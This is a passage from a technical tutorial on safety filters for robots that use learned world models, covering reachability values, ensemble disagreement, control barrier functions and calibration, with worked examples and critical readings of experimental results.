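An engineer should first find out where the spread comes from. Samples from one network, a standard deviation that the network outputs, heads on a shared network and fully separate networks can all be called "ensemble uncertainty" or something similar, but they miss different errors. Singh's results favour separate networks that each continue from their own predictions. The engineer should also check that the training loss doesn't push the predicted standard deviation to zero.

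For imagined rollouts, it is safer to use the highest disagreement so far than the latest value, since disagreement can return to normal after the prediction has gone wrong. MOReL's HALT state also preserves the warning, because a rollout that enters it cannot leave. MOPO lets rollouts return from uncertain states, which Yu and colleagues consider an advantage, but this becomes a weakness if the return happens only in the model's prediction. Using the highest value does not help when disagreement is low from the start, so imagined rollouts should also be short and restart from a new camera image as often as possible. In *Biased Dreams*, new images kept the error under control when disagreement gave no warning.

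The engineer should also test the signal on the kinds of actions it will be used to judge. If a planner will propose unusual movements, the engineer should execute some of them, in simulation if necessary, and check whether disagreement ranks the resulting prediction errors better than the number of steps does. The engineer should measure error in something the task depends on, such as the cup's position, and not only in the image features. A good ranking is enough for choosing between plans, but the engineer should never treat a disagreement of 2 cm as an error of 2 cm.

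During operation, prediction error can reveal mistakes that disagreement missed. An engineer can record both for every action and look for cases where disagreement is low but the error is large. In these cases the models share an error, which shows where to collect new data or add a sensor. In the cup example, one push on the rubber mat would expose the problem, and a force sensor in the gripper could let later models distinguish the mat from the table.

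If labelled failures are available, a classifier can be trained to predict failure from the world model's predicted future. *Foresight* (2026) trains one on a world model's latent predictions, using only a success or failure label for each rollout. *ContactGuard* (2026) predicts the result of a proposed grasp and stops the robot before contact if the result looks like a failure. Such a classifier can flag a failure that disagreement would miss because every model confidently predicts it, such as a dropped mug. But if the world model wrongly predicts a successful grasp, the classifier may let the robot go ahead.

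## Learning a value that says whether failure can still be avoided

World models can agree on a prediction that ends in disaster, so an engineer also needs a measure of how dangerous the predicted state is. The reachability value, which comes from a control theory method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, provides one. It can show that failure is already unavoidable even though the state still looks fine. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot that yanks an open bag of Skittles up by its closed end. For a moment all the sweets are still inside, but the robot can no longer keep them there by slowing down or turning the bag.

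### The failure margin and the reachability value

The method starts with a failure margin $l(z)$, which is negative if the state $z$ is a failure. To keep a robot away from a wall, for example, an engineer could use the distance to the wall minus the smallest distance allowed. The states with a negative margin form the failure set. The unsafe set is usually larger, because it also contains every state from which the robot cannot avoid entering the failure set.

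*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small simulated car on a race track. The car can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. It needs 0.12 m to brake from 0.5 m/s to its minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, but 1.12 m to brake from 1.5 m/s. The set of positions from which the car can stay on the track therefore shrinks as its speed rises, even though the track's edges don't move.

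The reachability value $V(z)$ is the smallest margin the robot will encounter from $z$ onwards if it acts as safely as possible. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

$$V(z) = \min\{\,l(z),\ \max_a V(z')\,\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The maximum picks the safest action, and the minimum keeps a record of the worst moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a hundred good steps could outweigh one fall, but here nothing that happens later can cancel a failure. If $V(z)$ is negative, the robot cannot avoid failure. The same calculation also gives a fallback policy, which always takes the action with the highest $V(z')$.

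Suppose a cart rolls along a table, one cell per step. When it brakes, it rolls one more cell and stops. Cell 4 is the edge, where the cart falls. The margin is the distance to the edge minus 0.5, so it is 1.5 at cell 2, 0.5 at cell 3 and −0.5 at cell 4.

A cart standing still at cell 3 can stay there, so its value is 0.5. A cart moving at cell 3 has the same margin, but it reaches cell 4 whether it brakes or not:

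$$V = \min\{0.5,\ \max(-0.5, -0.5)\} = -0.5.$$

A cart moving at cell 2 can roll on to cell 3 at full speed, which has a value of −0.5, or brake and stop at cell 3, which has a value of 0.5:

$$V = \min\{1.5,\ \max(-0.5, 0.5)\} = 0.5.$$

A monitor that used only the margin would classify both carts at cell 3 as safe and raise the alarm only when the moving one fell. The reachability value shows that cell 2 is the last place where the moving cart can avoid falling, and that it must brake there.

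Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the cart stops the moment it brakes. Braking at cell 3 then seems to leave the cart standing there, so the value for the moving cart becomes $\min\{0.5, \max(-0.5, 0.5)\} = 0.5$. A robot relying on this value would let the cart roll on from cell 2 and brake at cell 3, one cell too late. The calculation is correct given the wrong prediction, so an engineer has to check the world model for errors separately.

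### Why learning needs a discount

For a simple system with known dynamics, software can solve the equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per dimension, the grid needs a million points for three dimensions and ten billion for five. One of the world models that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used has a latent state with 544 dimensions, too many for a grid. The alternative is to train a neural network to estimate $V$ with reinforcement learning. The network's initial estimates are arbitrary, and training repeatedly moves each one towards the right-hand side of the equation.

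The equation above is unsuitable for this because it can have several solutions. If the cart is standing still at cell 3 and stays there, its state doesn't change, so the equation reduces to $V = \min\{0.5, V\}$. The correct value of 0.5 satisfies this, but so does −100. If the network initially output −100 for this state, training on the equation would never correct it.

The remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1:

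$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,l(z) + \gamma \min\{\,l(z),\ \max_a V(z')\,\}$$

For the standing cart, a guess of −100 now moves a little closer to 0.5 with every update, and 0.5 is the only solution. If any two sets of guesses differ by at most $d$, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one update. An update with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, established this link between reachability and reinforcement learning, and also showed that discounting makes the solution continuous. The learned safety filters below use the discounted equation from *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, by Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019). *Formalizing the Relationship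 between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar convergence result for a version that adds up a penalty over time.

Discounting also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is 0.5 until a failure and −0.5 from then on. A state that inevitably leads to failure in $n$ steps then has the value $0.5 - \gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is positive for any failure at least 69 steps away, so on a robot that makes 15 decisions per second, a failure that is certain to happen in 4.6 seconds would look avoidable. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, which Nakamura and colleagues used, the failure has to be about 6,900 steps away, or nearly eight minutes, before it looks avoidable. However, the higher $\gamma$ slows learning. The error in the standing cart's value takes about 6,900 updates to halve, compared with 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

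### Building a latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy wanted a robot to avoid failures that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling sweets. To build their latent safety filter, they solve the discounted equation on the latent states of a world model.

The first stage is to train the world model on recorded rollouts, some of which must contain failures so that the model can learn to predict them. For the Skittles bag, the researchers recorded 1,000 rollouts of random movements, 150 in which a person picked up the bag without spilling and 150 in which the person spilled the contents. Their world model, DINO-WM, takes image features from the pretrained network DINOv2 and predicts how an action will change them.

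Next comes the failure margin, which a small classifier learns from images that people have labelled as safe or failed. Its training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max(0,\ \delta - l(z)) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}}\max(0,\ \delta + l(z)).$$

A state adds nothing to the loss if it is safe and its margin is above the positive constant $\delta$, or if it has failed and its margin is below $-\delta$. People only have to label whether a failure has already happened, so an image of a bag that is about to spill counts as safe. The reachability calculation has to detect the danger.

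The third stage trains two networks entirely inside the world model, so the robot does not have to move or spill anything. One network learns the value, and the other learns the fallback policy by choosing actions to which the first assigns high values. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary latent state might not correspond to any real scene. In the simulated car experiment described below, the rollouts also stop after 25 steps to limit how far they drift from the training data.

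The finished filter checks each action before the robot executes it. The world model predicts the next latent state under the proposed action, and the value network evaluates that state. If the value is above a threshold, the robot executes the proposed action; otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action. The threshold would be zero if every part were exact, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in their block-lifting simulation and 0.3 on the physical robot to allow for delays and for errors in the learned value.

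### How well the filter worked

The researchers kept the first test simple so they could compare the learned value with a nearly exact one computed on a grid. A simulated car drove at 1 m/s, could go straight or turn left or right, and had to avoid a round obstacle. The latent filter received an overhead image and the car's heading. A comparison filter used the same learning method but received the car's true position and dynamics.

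The latent filter classified about 1 percent of the unsafe states as safe, against 5 percent for the comparison filter, but it also classified about 3 percent of the safe states as unsafe, against 1 percent. From 250 states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle, the latent filter's fallback policy avoided it 240 times and the comparison filter's avoided it 246 times. Working from images therefore reduced performance only slightly here, but the world model had trained on 2,000 rollouts of random driving that covered this small space well.

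In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a rule against collisions would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The reachability value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

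Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, which learns the risk that its own cautious policy will cause a failure and overrides actions whose risk is too high. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier, and each supervised the same task policy in 50 rollouts:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
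| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter prevented 8 of the 18 failures without making the robot give up. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the filter is less sensitive to its settings than SQRL, but they report results for only one threshold for their filter, so the table doesn't show whether this is true.

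They first let a person steer the physical robot, a Franka arm. The filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag, slowed sideways movements and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end. They then used the same filter with two diffusion policies. They had trained the strong policy on 100 careful demonstrations and the weak one on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. During those demonstrations, the opening was sealed so nothing could fall out.

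The weak policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 rollouts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, which is the 63.6 percent reduction given in the paper's summary. It also spilled less each time with the filter. Three of the four spills were a single Skittle and the fourth was 24 percent of the bag, whereas without the filter the policy often lost about 85 percent. The strong policy dropped one Skittle in 15 rollouts both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make it worse.

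The filter still worked when the colour of the Skittles bag was changed or the table was covered with a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image features carried over to the new bags but the predicted motion did not.

For the weak policy, they counted spills but not completed lifts. A filter that froze the robot would also have prevented every spill, so the spill count does not measure how useful the robot remained. A later experiment with the same task measured this, and the result was less favourable.

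### Intervening smoothly

The filter above leaves the policy's action unchanged until the value reaches the threshold, then replaces it completely. If the policy keeps outputting actions that lead towards danger, the robot can alternate between the policy's actions and the filter's replacements, or stop making progress.

A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function whose positive region the robot can always remain in, and it also limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of that region. In the version that Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, the robot executes the action $a$ that is closest to the policy's action and satisfies

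$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(V(z) - \epsilon\big).$$

Here $Q(z,a)$ is the value after taking action $a$, $V(z)$ is the value after taking the safest action, $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $V(z) = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. The next action must keep the value at 0.45 or higher, and the one after that at about 0.41 or higher. A switching filter with a threshold of zero would allow the value to drop from 0.5 to 0.01 in one step and then have to take over at the last moment.

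The latent values described above are poorly suited to comparing candidate actions. The classifier learns only two labels, so its margin is high for nearly all safe states and drops abruptly at the failure boundary. The value inherits this shape, so all the candidate actions look about equally safe until it is almost too late to avoid failure. The value network was also trained mainly on the fallback policy's cautious movements, with few examples of the task policy's movements, which the filter has to compare.

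Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues made two changes. They penalised the classifier when its slope between safe and failed examples departed from a chosen steepness, which requires no new labels. They also used a task policy to generate half of the imagined training rollouts. This makes the value more accurate for the actions that policy proposes, but it makes the filter less general, because it is no longer designed to work equally well with any policy.

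They support the first change with a theorem. If the margin's steepness is at most $L_l$, and one step of the dynamics multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most $L_f$, the value's steepness is at most

$$L_l \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues conclude that a smooth value needs a smooth margin. But the theorem only gives an upper bound, so it shows that a smooth margin is sufficient, not that it is necessary. It also requires $\gamma L_f < 1$, which for $\gamma = 0.9999$ means that one step can increase the distance between two states by at most 0.01 percent. This is unlikely to hold for a block that can either tip over or settle back. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the conclusion than the theorem is.

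In a simulation with a car and two obstacles, the slope penalty cut the largest one-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. The unfiltered policy avoided a collision in 41 percent of rollouts, and every filter raised this to at least 97 percent. Smooth filtering reduced the average size of a correction compared with switching, by 45 percent with the penalty and 13 percent without it. Part of the difference between these reductions arose because the switching filter made larger corrections with the penalty (2.0) than without it (1.5). The smooth filter's averages were closer, at 1.1 with the penalty and 1.3 without it.

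The results on the Skittles task are clearer. The researchers ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The diffusion policy usually acted dangerously from one position, acted safely from another and behaved inconsistently from the third.

| Filter | Spilled | Never lifted the bag | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth, without slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
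| Smooth, with slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Switching prevented every spill, but the robot stalled instead, so the share of successful lifts did not change. The full method steered the gripper to a safer grasp and let the policy continue. From the dangerous starting position, it succeeded in every trial, compared with 10 percent for switching. From the third position, it succeeded in only 40 percent, because its corrections sometimes took the robot into situations that the diffusion policy had not learned to handle. Its overall success rate of 80 percent depends on weighting the three starting positions equally.

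Searching for the closest acceptable action is fast because $Q$ evaluates an action directly. The filter compared 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model on each candidate instead took 115 milliseconds for 30 candidates and ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card at 50.

### Giving the constraint as an image

The filters described so far can avoid only the failure they were trained on. If a robot has to sweep crumbs away from the left side of a table today and from the right side tomorrow, it needs two classifiers and two value functions. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a single filter that accepts the constraint as an image at run time, such as a picture of crumbs in the forbidden area.

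The failure margin becomes

$$l(z; z_c) = -\,\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c),$$

where $z_c$ is the latent state of the constraint image and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The tildes mark the output of an extra network, called a projector, that keeps the features relevant to failure. The projector is necessary because the world model's own features mix these with everything else in the image. On a simulated car task, the filter classified 48 percent of unsafe states as safe without the projector and 8 percent with it.

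During training, the value and fallback networks receive the constraint as an additional input, and any image from the recorded rollouts can serve as that constraint. Agrawal and colleagues then use conformal prediction to decide how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. They calibrate on pairs that show the same failure, so the guarantee limits how often the margin misses a failure, whereas the recipe for alarms given earlier limits false alarms. The guarantee covers only the margin, not any errors the value network adds.

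AnySafe's flexibility did little to reduce its accuracy in the car simulation. Across 50 different constraint images, its fallback policy avoided failure from 92 percent of the starting states where failure was avoidable. A latent filter trained for one fixed obstacle achieved 91 percent on that obstacle. Changing the definition of failure from coming within 0.5 m of the forbidden position to coming within 0.3 m required only a new threshold, and reduced the car's average closest approach from 0.57 to 0.38 m.

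Agrawal and colleagues had a physical arm with a brush replay 30 sweeps that pushed small objects towards forbidden areas. AnySafe kept the objects out more reliably than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for one area. When the forbidden area lay between two of those areas, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did. However, the researchers claim only that AnySafe can adapt to images like those in the world model's training data.

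### A safe set made of past successes

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), an older approach, defines a state as safe if the robot has previously completed the task from it. The robot then has a known way to avoid failure, which is to complete the task again, so the method doesn't need to compute the safest possible behaviour.

The safe set is a classifier $f$ on latent states. For each recorded state $z_t$, its training target is

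$$\max\{\,\mathbb{1}[z_t \text{ belongs to a successful rollout}],\ \gamma f(z_{t+1})\,\}.$$

The second term raises the target for a state in a failed rollout when the next state looks safe. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the next state scores 1, the current state's target is 0.9 even though the rollout later failed. This resembles the safety Bellman equation, but it uses the recorded next state instead of the best one the robot could have reached.

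LS3 uses the classifier for planning. It simulates many short action sequences, rejects those that end outside the safe set or are too likely to violate a constraint on the way, and executes the first action of the best remaining one. It plans again after each step, and the safe set grows as the robot succeeds in new ways.

This definition can exclude safe states. If every successful cart stopped at cell 2, a cart standing still at cell 3 would be outside the safe set, even though its reachability value is 0.5. However, LS3 favours states from which the robot can finish its task, while a reachability value can be high for a robot that does nothing.

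Wilcox and colleagues measured success and constraint violations while the robot was still learning. In a simulated task of pushing three blocks, LS3 succeeded in 65 percent of training rollouts, compared with 37 percent without the safe set and 47 percent for the best alternative algorithm. Its constraint violation rate was 11 percent, compared with 3 percent for one alternative. They explain that this alternative often failed to do the task and so spent less time near the constraints. On a simulated reaching task, the safe set cut violations from 25 to 10 percent. They also tested LS3 on a surgical robot that guided a cable around an obstacle. LS3 soon outperformed its demonstrations, while two alternative algorithms failed to learn the task.

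### What the world model does not provide

A policy's action entropy is available as soon as the policy exists, and ensemble disagreement needs only more copies of a model. A reachability value takes more work, because the world model provides only the latent state and the prediction of what follows an action. It does not define failure or contain a value or a fallback policy.

| Method | Labels | Networks trained besides the world model |
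|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | First failed image in each rollout | Failure classifier, value, fallback policy |
| Smooth latent filter | Safe or failed images | Smoothed classifier, value for each action, fallback policy |
| AnySafe | Positions of objects in the images | Projector, value and fallback policy that accept a constraint image |
| LS3 | Rollouts that reached the goal, states that violated a constraint | Classifiers for the safe set, goal and constraints, and a value for task progress |

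Labelling can be quick if the failure is easy to see. For the Skittles filter, a person marked the first image with spilled sweets in each of the 1,300 rollouts, which took about two and a half hours. AnySafe's sweeping experiment needed more detailed labels, with object positions for 300 rollouts and another 4,000 images for calibration. Simulators can supply such labels automatically. On a real robot, labelling a failure that the cameras cannot see, such as a cracked cup, would require another sensor or a person to inspect the result.

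Learning the value takes computation but no further robot time. The value has to be relearned if the world model changes, because that model provides both the value network's input and its predicted futures. Adding a new kind of failure also means training a new classifier and value, except in AnySafe. The filter can often stay the same when the task policy changes, as it did for the two diffusion policies and the human operator.

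## Checking and repairing a learned reachability value

A latent safety filter can be wrong in several ways even when all its networks have trained without trouble, and each kind of error needs its own check. The robot may encounter a situation absent from the training data, or the latent state may lack information needed to tell whether an action is safe. The filter may block many safe actions for every dangerous one it stops. The value network may be a poor solution to the safety Bellman equation.

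### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of the first error. A simulated car must stay out of a rectangular area, but the training data contain no drives into it. In the world model's prediction of such a drive, the car suddenly reappears in a safe place. A reachability value trained on these predictions will rate the drive as safe.

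Their method, UNISafe, counts an unfamiliar prediction as a failure in its own right. It replaces the failure margin $l(z)$ with

$$\min\{\,l(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\},$$

where $u$ is the ensemble disagreement about the step that led to $z$, $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same, so the fallback policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar territory as well as from known failures.

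UNISafe measures disagreement among several extra networks, which are trained alongside the finished world model to predict the next latent state as a Gaussian. Its measure, the Jensen-Rényi divergence, has the same form as the entropy-based measure given earlier for copies of a policy, but uses the entropy $-\log\int p^2$, which is easy to compute exactly for a mixture of Gaussians.

Suppose two networks predict that a block will slide 10 cm and 14 cm. If each has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the divergence is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 4 cm, the divergence is 0.12, because the predictions largely overlap. The variance of the two means is 4 cm² in both cases, so a filter based on that variance would treat ordinary randomness as a lack of knowledge.

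Seo and colleagues set the threshold by taking a high quantile of the disagreement within each held-out rollout, then a high quantile of those values across rollouts. As with the alarm thresholds described earlier, this limits only false alarms. Accuracy can depend heavily on the exact threshold. In a car test where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter correctly classified 93 percent of safe states and 95 percent of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states classified correctly to 43 percent.

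A harder simulation had a robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The comparison filter, LatentSafe, is the latent safety filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, which has no check for unfamiliar predictions. Each filter supervised the same policy from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
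| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The version with the plain variance failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe as having the lowest failure rate. The robot finished its task far more often with the divergence than with the variance. UNISafe still overrode 38 percent of actions, compared with 7 percent for LatentSafe. On a physical arm playing Jenga, UNISafe reduced collapses when the researchers replayed 50 recorded rollouts that had toppled the tower.

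### A road that is more slippery than it looks

UNISafe helps only if disagreement rises where the world model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) constructs a case where it does not. A world model was trained on 1,500 simulated drives, and then a slippery zone was added in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The car hit an obstacle under both LatentSafe and UNISafe. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold until the collision, and a map of the disagreement over many positions and headings showed no visible difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the road. All the networks in the ensemble had learned the normal speed, so they made the same error, as in the earlier example of the cup on a rubber mat.

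The car also hit the obstacle when using a third filter, ACoFi, which Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) designed to adjust its threshold while the robot is running. As Cao and Bansal describe it, ACoFi compares the value it first gave an action with a value recalculated from the state that followed, and becomes more cautious if the first value was too high. After the car entered the slippery zone, the recalculated value was no lower than the first for several steps, so ACoFi did not adjust its threshold. Both values come from a value function trained in the same wrong world model, so they can be consistent even when both are wrong.

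Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly. At each step they compare the predicted latent state $\hat z_t$ with the latent state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new camera image. In the slippery zone, the distance between them, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert$, rose sharply. The filter then replaces the value of the next predicted state with the worst value nearby:

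$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \le r} V(z)$$

If the predicted state has a value of 0.4 but some state within the radius $r$ has a value of −0.1, the filter uses −0.1 and intervenes. When the world model has been accurate, the radius is small and the correction has little effect. In the car test, the growing radius triggered the fallback policy early enough to avoid the obstacle.

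The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that updates its error level after every observation. The radius is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the errors so far, and

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate of misses, $\lambda$ is a step size and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the settings in the arm experiments, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. Five misses in a row would take it from 0.2 to zero, which calls for an infinite radius. A cap prevents this, since a very large radius would include latent states that correspond to no real scene. Cao and Bansal set the cap from held-out rollouts, and the filter starts at the cap until it has observed enough errors of its own.

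### How well the correction worked

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or feeding it old camera images. Their filter now had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe failed even less often, but it often left the task unfinished. Its disagreement, the same kind of signal that stayed too low on the slippery road, repeatedly rose above the threshold here and the robot stalled.

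The physical test used replays of a robot throwing a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the throw was suddenly forceful, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented most. When the camera images were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters prevented failure in half as many replays as the new one. The search for the worst value raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 available.

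These disturbances suit a method based on prediction error, because mismatched time steps and old images directly increase that error. A constantly high error keeps the filter conservative, which rescues failing replays but can disrupt good ones. Because the replays followed a fixed sequence of actions, they did not test whether a policy could continue the task after an intervention.

Cao and Bansal prove a coverage theorem for the radius. In a rollout of $T$ steps, the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most

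$$\alpha + \alpha_{\mathrm{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{\lambda T},$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\mathrm{cal}}$, where $\alpha_{\mathrm{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\mathrm{cal}}$ are the error levels used to set the cap. For a 100-step rollout with the settings from the vase simulation, the bound is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17. The radius can therefore be too small on 47 percent of the steps without violating the theorem, and those steps could include all the dangerous ones.

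The theorem also requires the new rollout to be exchangeable with the rollouts used to set the cap. The adaptive rule alone doesn't need this assumption, but only because it can make the radius infinite. A slippery road missing from the calibration data breaks the assumption, and the filter's own recovery actions can break it too, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge.

Even a radius that always contains the true latent state would not guarantee safety. The value function learned how much room the car needs to turn at normal speed, so its values on the slippery road can be too high everywhere within the radius. The filter also reacts only after observing an error, which is too late if the obstacle is at the edge of the slippery zone. Cao and Bansal call their method reactive and do not claim a formal safety guarantee.

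### Facts that the cameras do not show

Prediction error in the latent state cannot reveal a fact that the latent state never contained. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell whether it is already violating a safety constraint. In a prediction gap, it can recognise a failure once it happens but cannot predict it.

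They created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C, but a colour camera shows its temperature only indirectly, by how much has melted. They trained one safety filter on colour images and another on colour and thermal images, each with its own world model. In 20 trials, the filter with the thermal camera always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed in 85 percent of trials.

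The colour-only fallback policy had not learned how to prevent overheating. In tests on recorded data, its world model wrongly predicted overheating in 15 percent of the 16-step stretches, compared with 0.4 percent for the model that used thermal images. In one example, it predicted overheating even though the robot was lifting the pan. If the model predicts the same danger whether the robot lifts the pan or leaves it on the hotplate, the fallback policy can't learn from those predictions that lifting is safer.

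For the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect spilled rice but not whether the bottle was full, while a touch sensor on the gripper gave some evidence of how full it was. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action chunks that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once.

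### Diagnosing the two gaps

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$. They train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and compute

$$\frac{H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy of the classifier}}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels. If half the images are unsafe, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A classifier that always outputs 50 percent has a cross-entropy of 1 bit and scores 0. One that always gives the correct label a probability of 90 percent has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits and scores 0.85.

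For the wax, colour images scored 0.22 and thermal images 0.80. Ordinary accuracy differed much less, at 87 and 97 percent, because a classifier can be right about most images when most of them are safe. The score is only a lower bound, so a low score may also mean that the information is present but a linear classifier could not extract it.

Rice spills need another diagnostic, because colour images scored 0.96 for detecting a spill that had already happened. Kim and colleagues give the world model three steps of history, let it predict the next 16 without new images, and check whether it correctly classifies them as safe or unsafe. Overall accuracy again didn't distinguish the models, since it was about 98 percent both with and without touch. On the few samples where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75 percent of the time. An engineer should therefore test predictions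 just before a failure, because overall accuracy includes many moments when the outcome is obvious.

### Training with a sensor that the robot will not have

Kim and colleagues found that the missing sensor can help even when it is used only during training. They trained a world model to reconstruct both colour and thermal images from colour images. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. The colour images still contained little information about temperature, with a mutual information score of 0.15, so although the filter had learned how to avoid overheating, it intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with the thermal camera.

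For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and recalibrated the filter's threshold. The filter simulates the next action chunk and blocks it if the predicted probability of a spill exceeds the threshold. It has no reachability value. They calibrated the threshold on 50 recorded spills, aiming to accept at most 12 percent of spill-causing sequences. This gave a threshold of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

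With a full bottle, both filters then let the robot spill rice in 14 percent of trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed the robot to pour in 18 percent of trials and the filter with touch in 60 percent. The camera-only filter was about as safe as the other because it blocked most pours, whether the bottle was full or empty.

### Measuring excess caution

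*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much of this caution is unavoidable given the latent state. If an encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, any filter that uses only this state must treat them alike, so it can block the unsafe action only by blocking the safe one too.

Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If one cell holds 60 safe transitions and one unsafe one, and the only other cell holds 40 transitions, all safe, the overlap is 60 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the unsafe transition only by refusing the 60 safe ones with it. The overlap is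 therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse while accepting nothing unsafe.

They tested this in a simulated maze through which a planner pushes a ball to a goal. A block stands in a random position and is visible only in the camera images. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. The researchers compared three encoders, trained a classifier on each as a filter, and used conformal prediction to limit accepted unsafe actions to 2 percent:

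| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the unchanged world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 30% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 2.1% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 2.1% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter with the separate encoder reduced collisions to 7 percent. The other two filters had fewer collisions still, partly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

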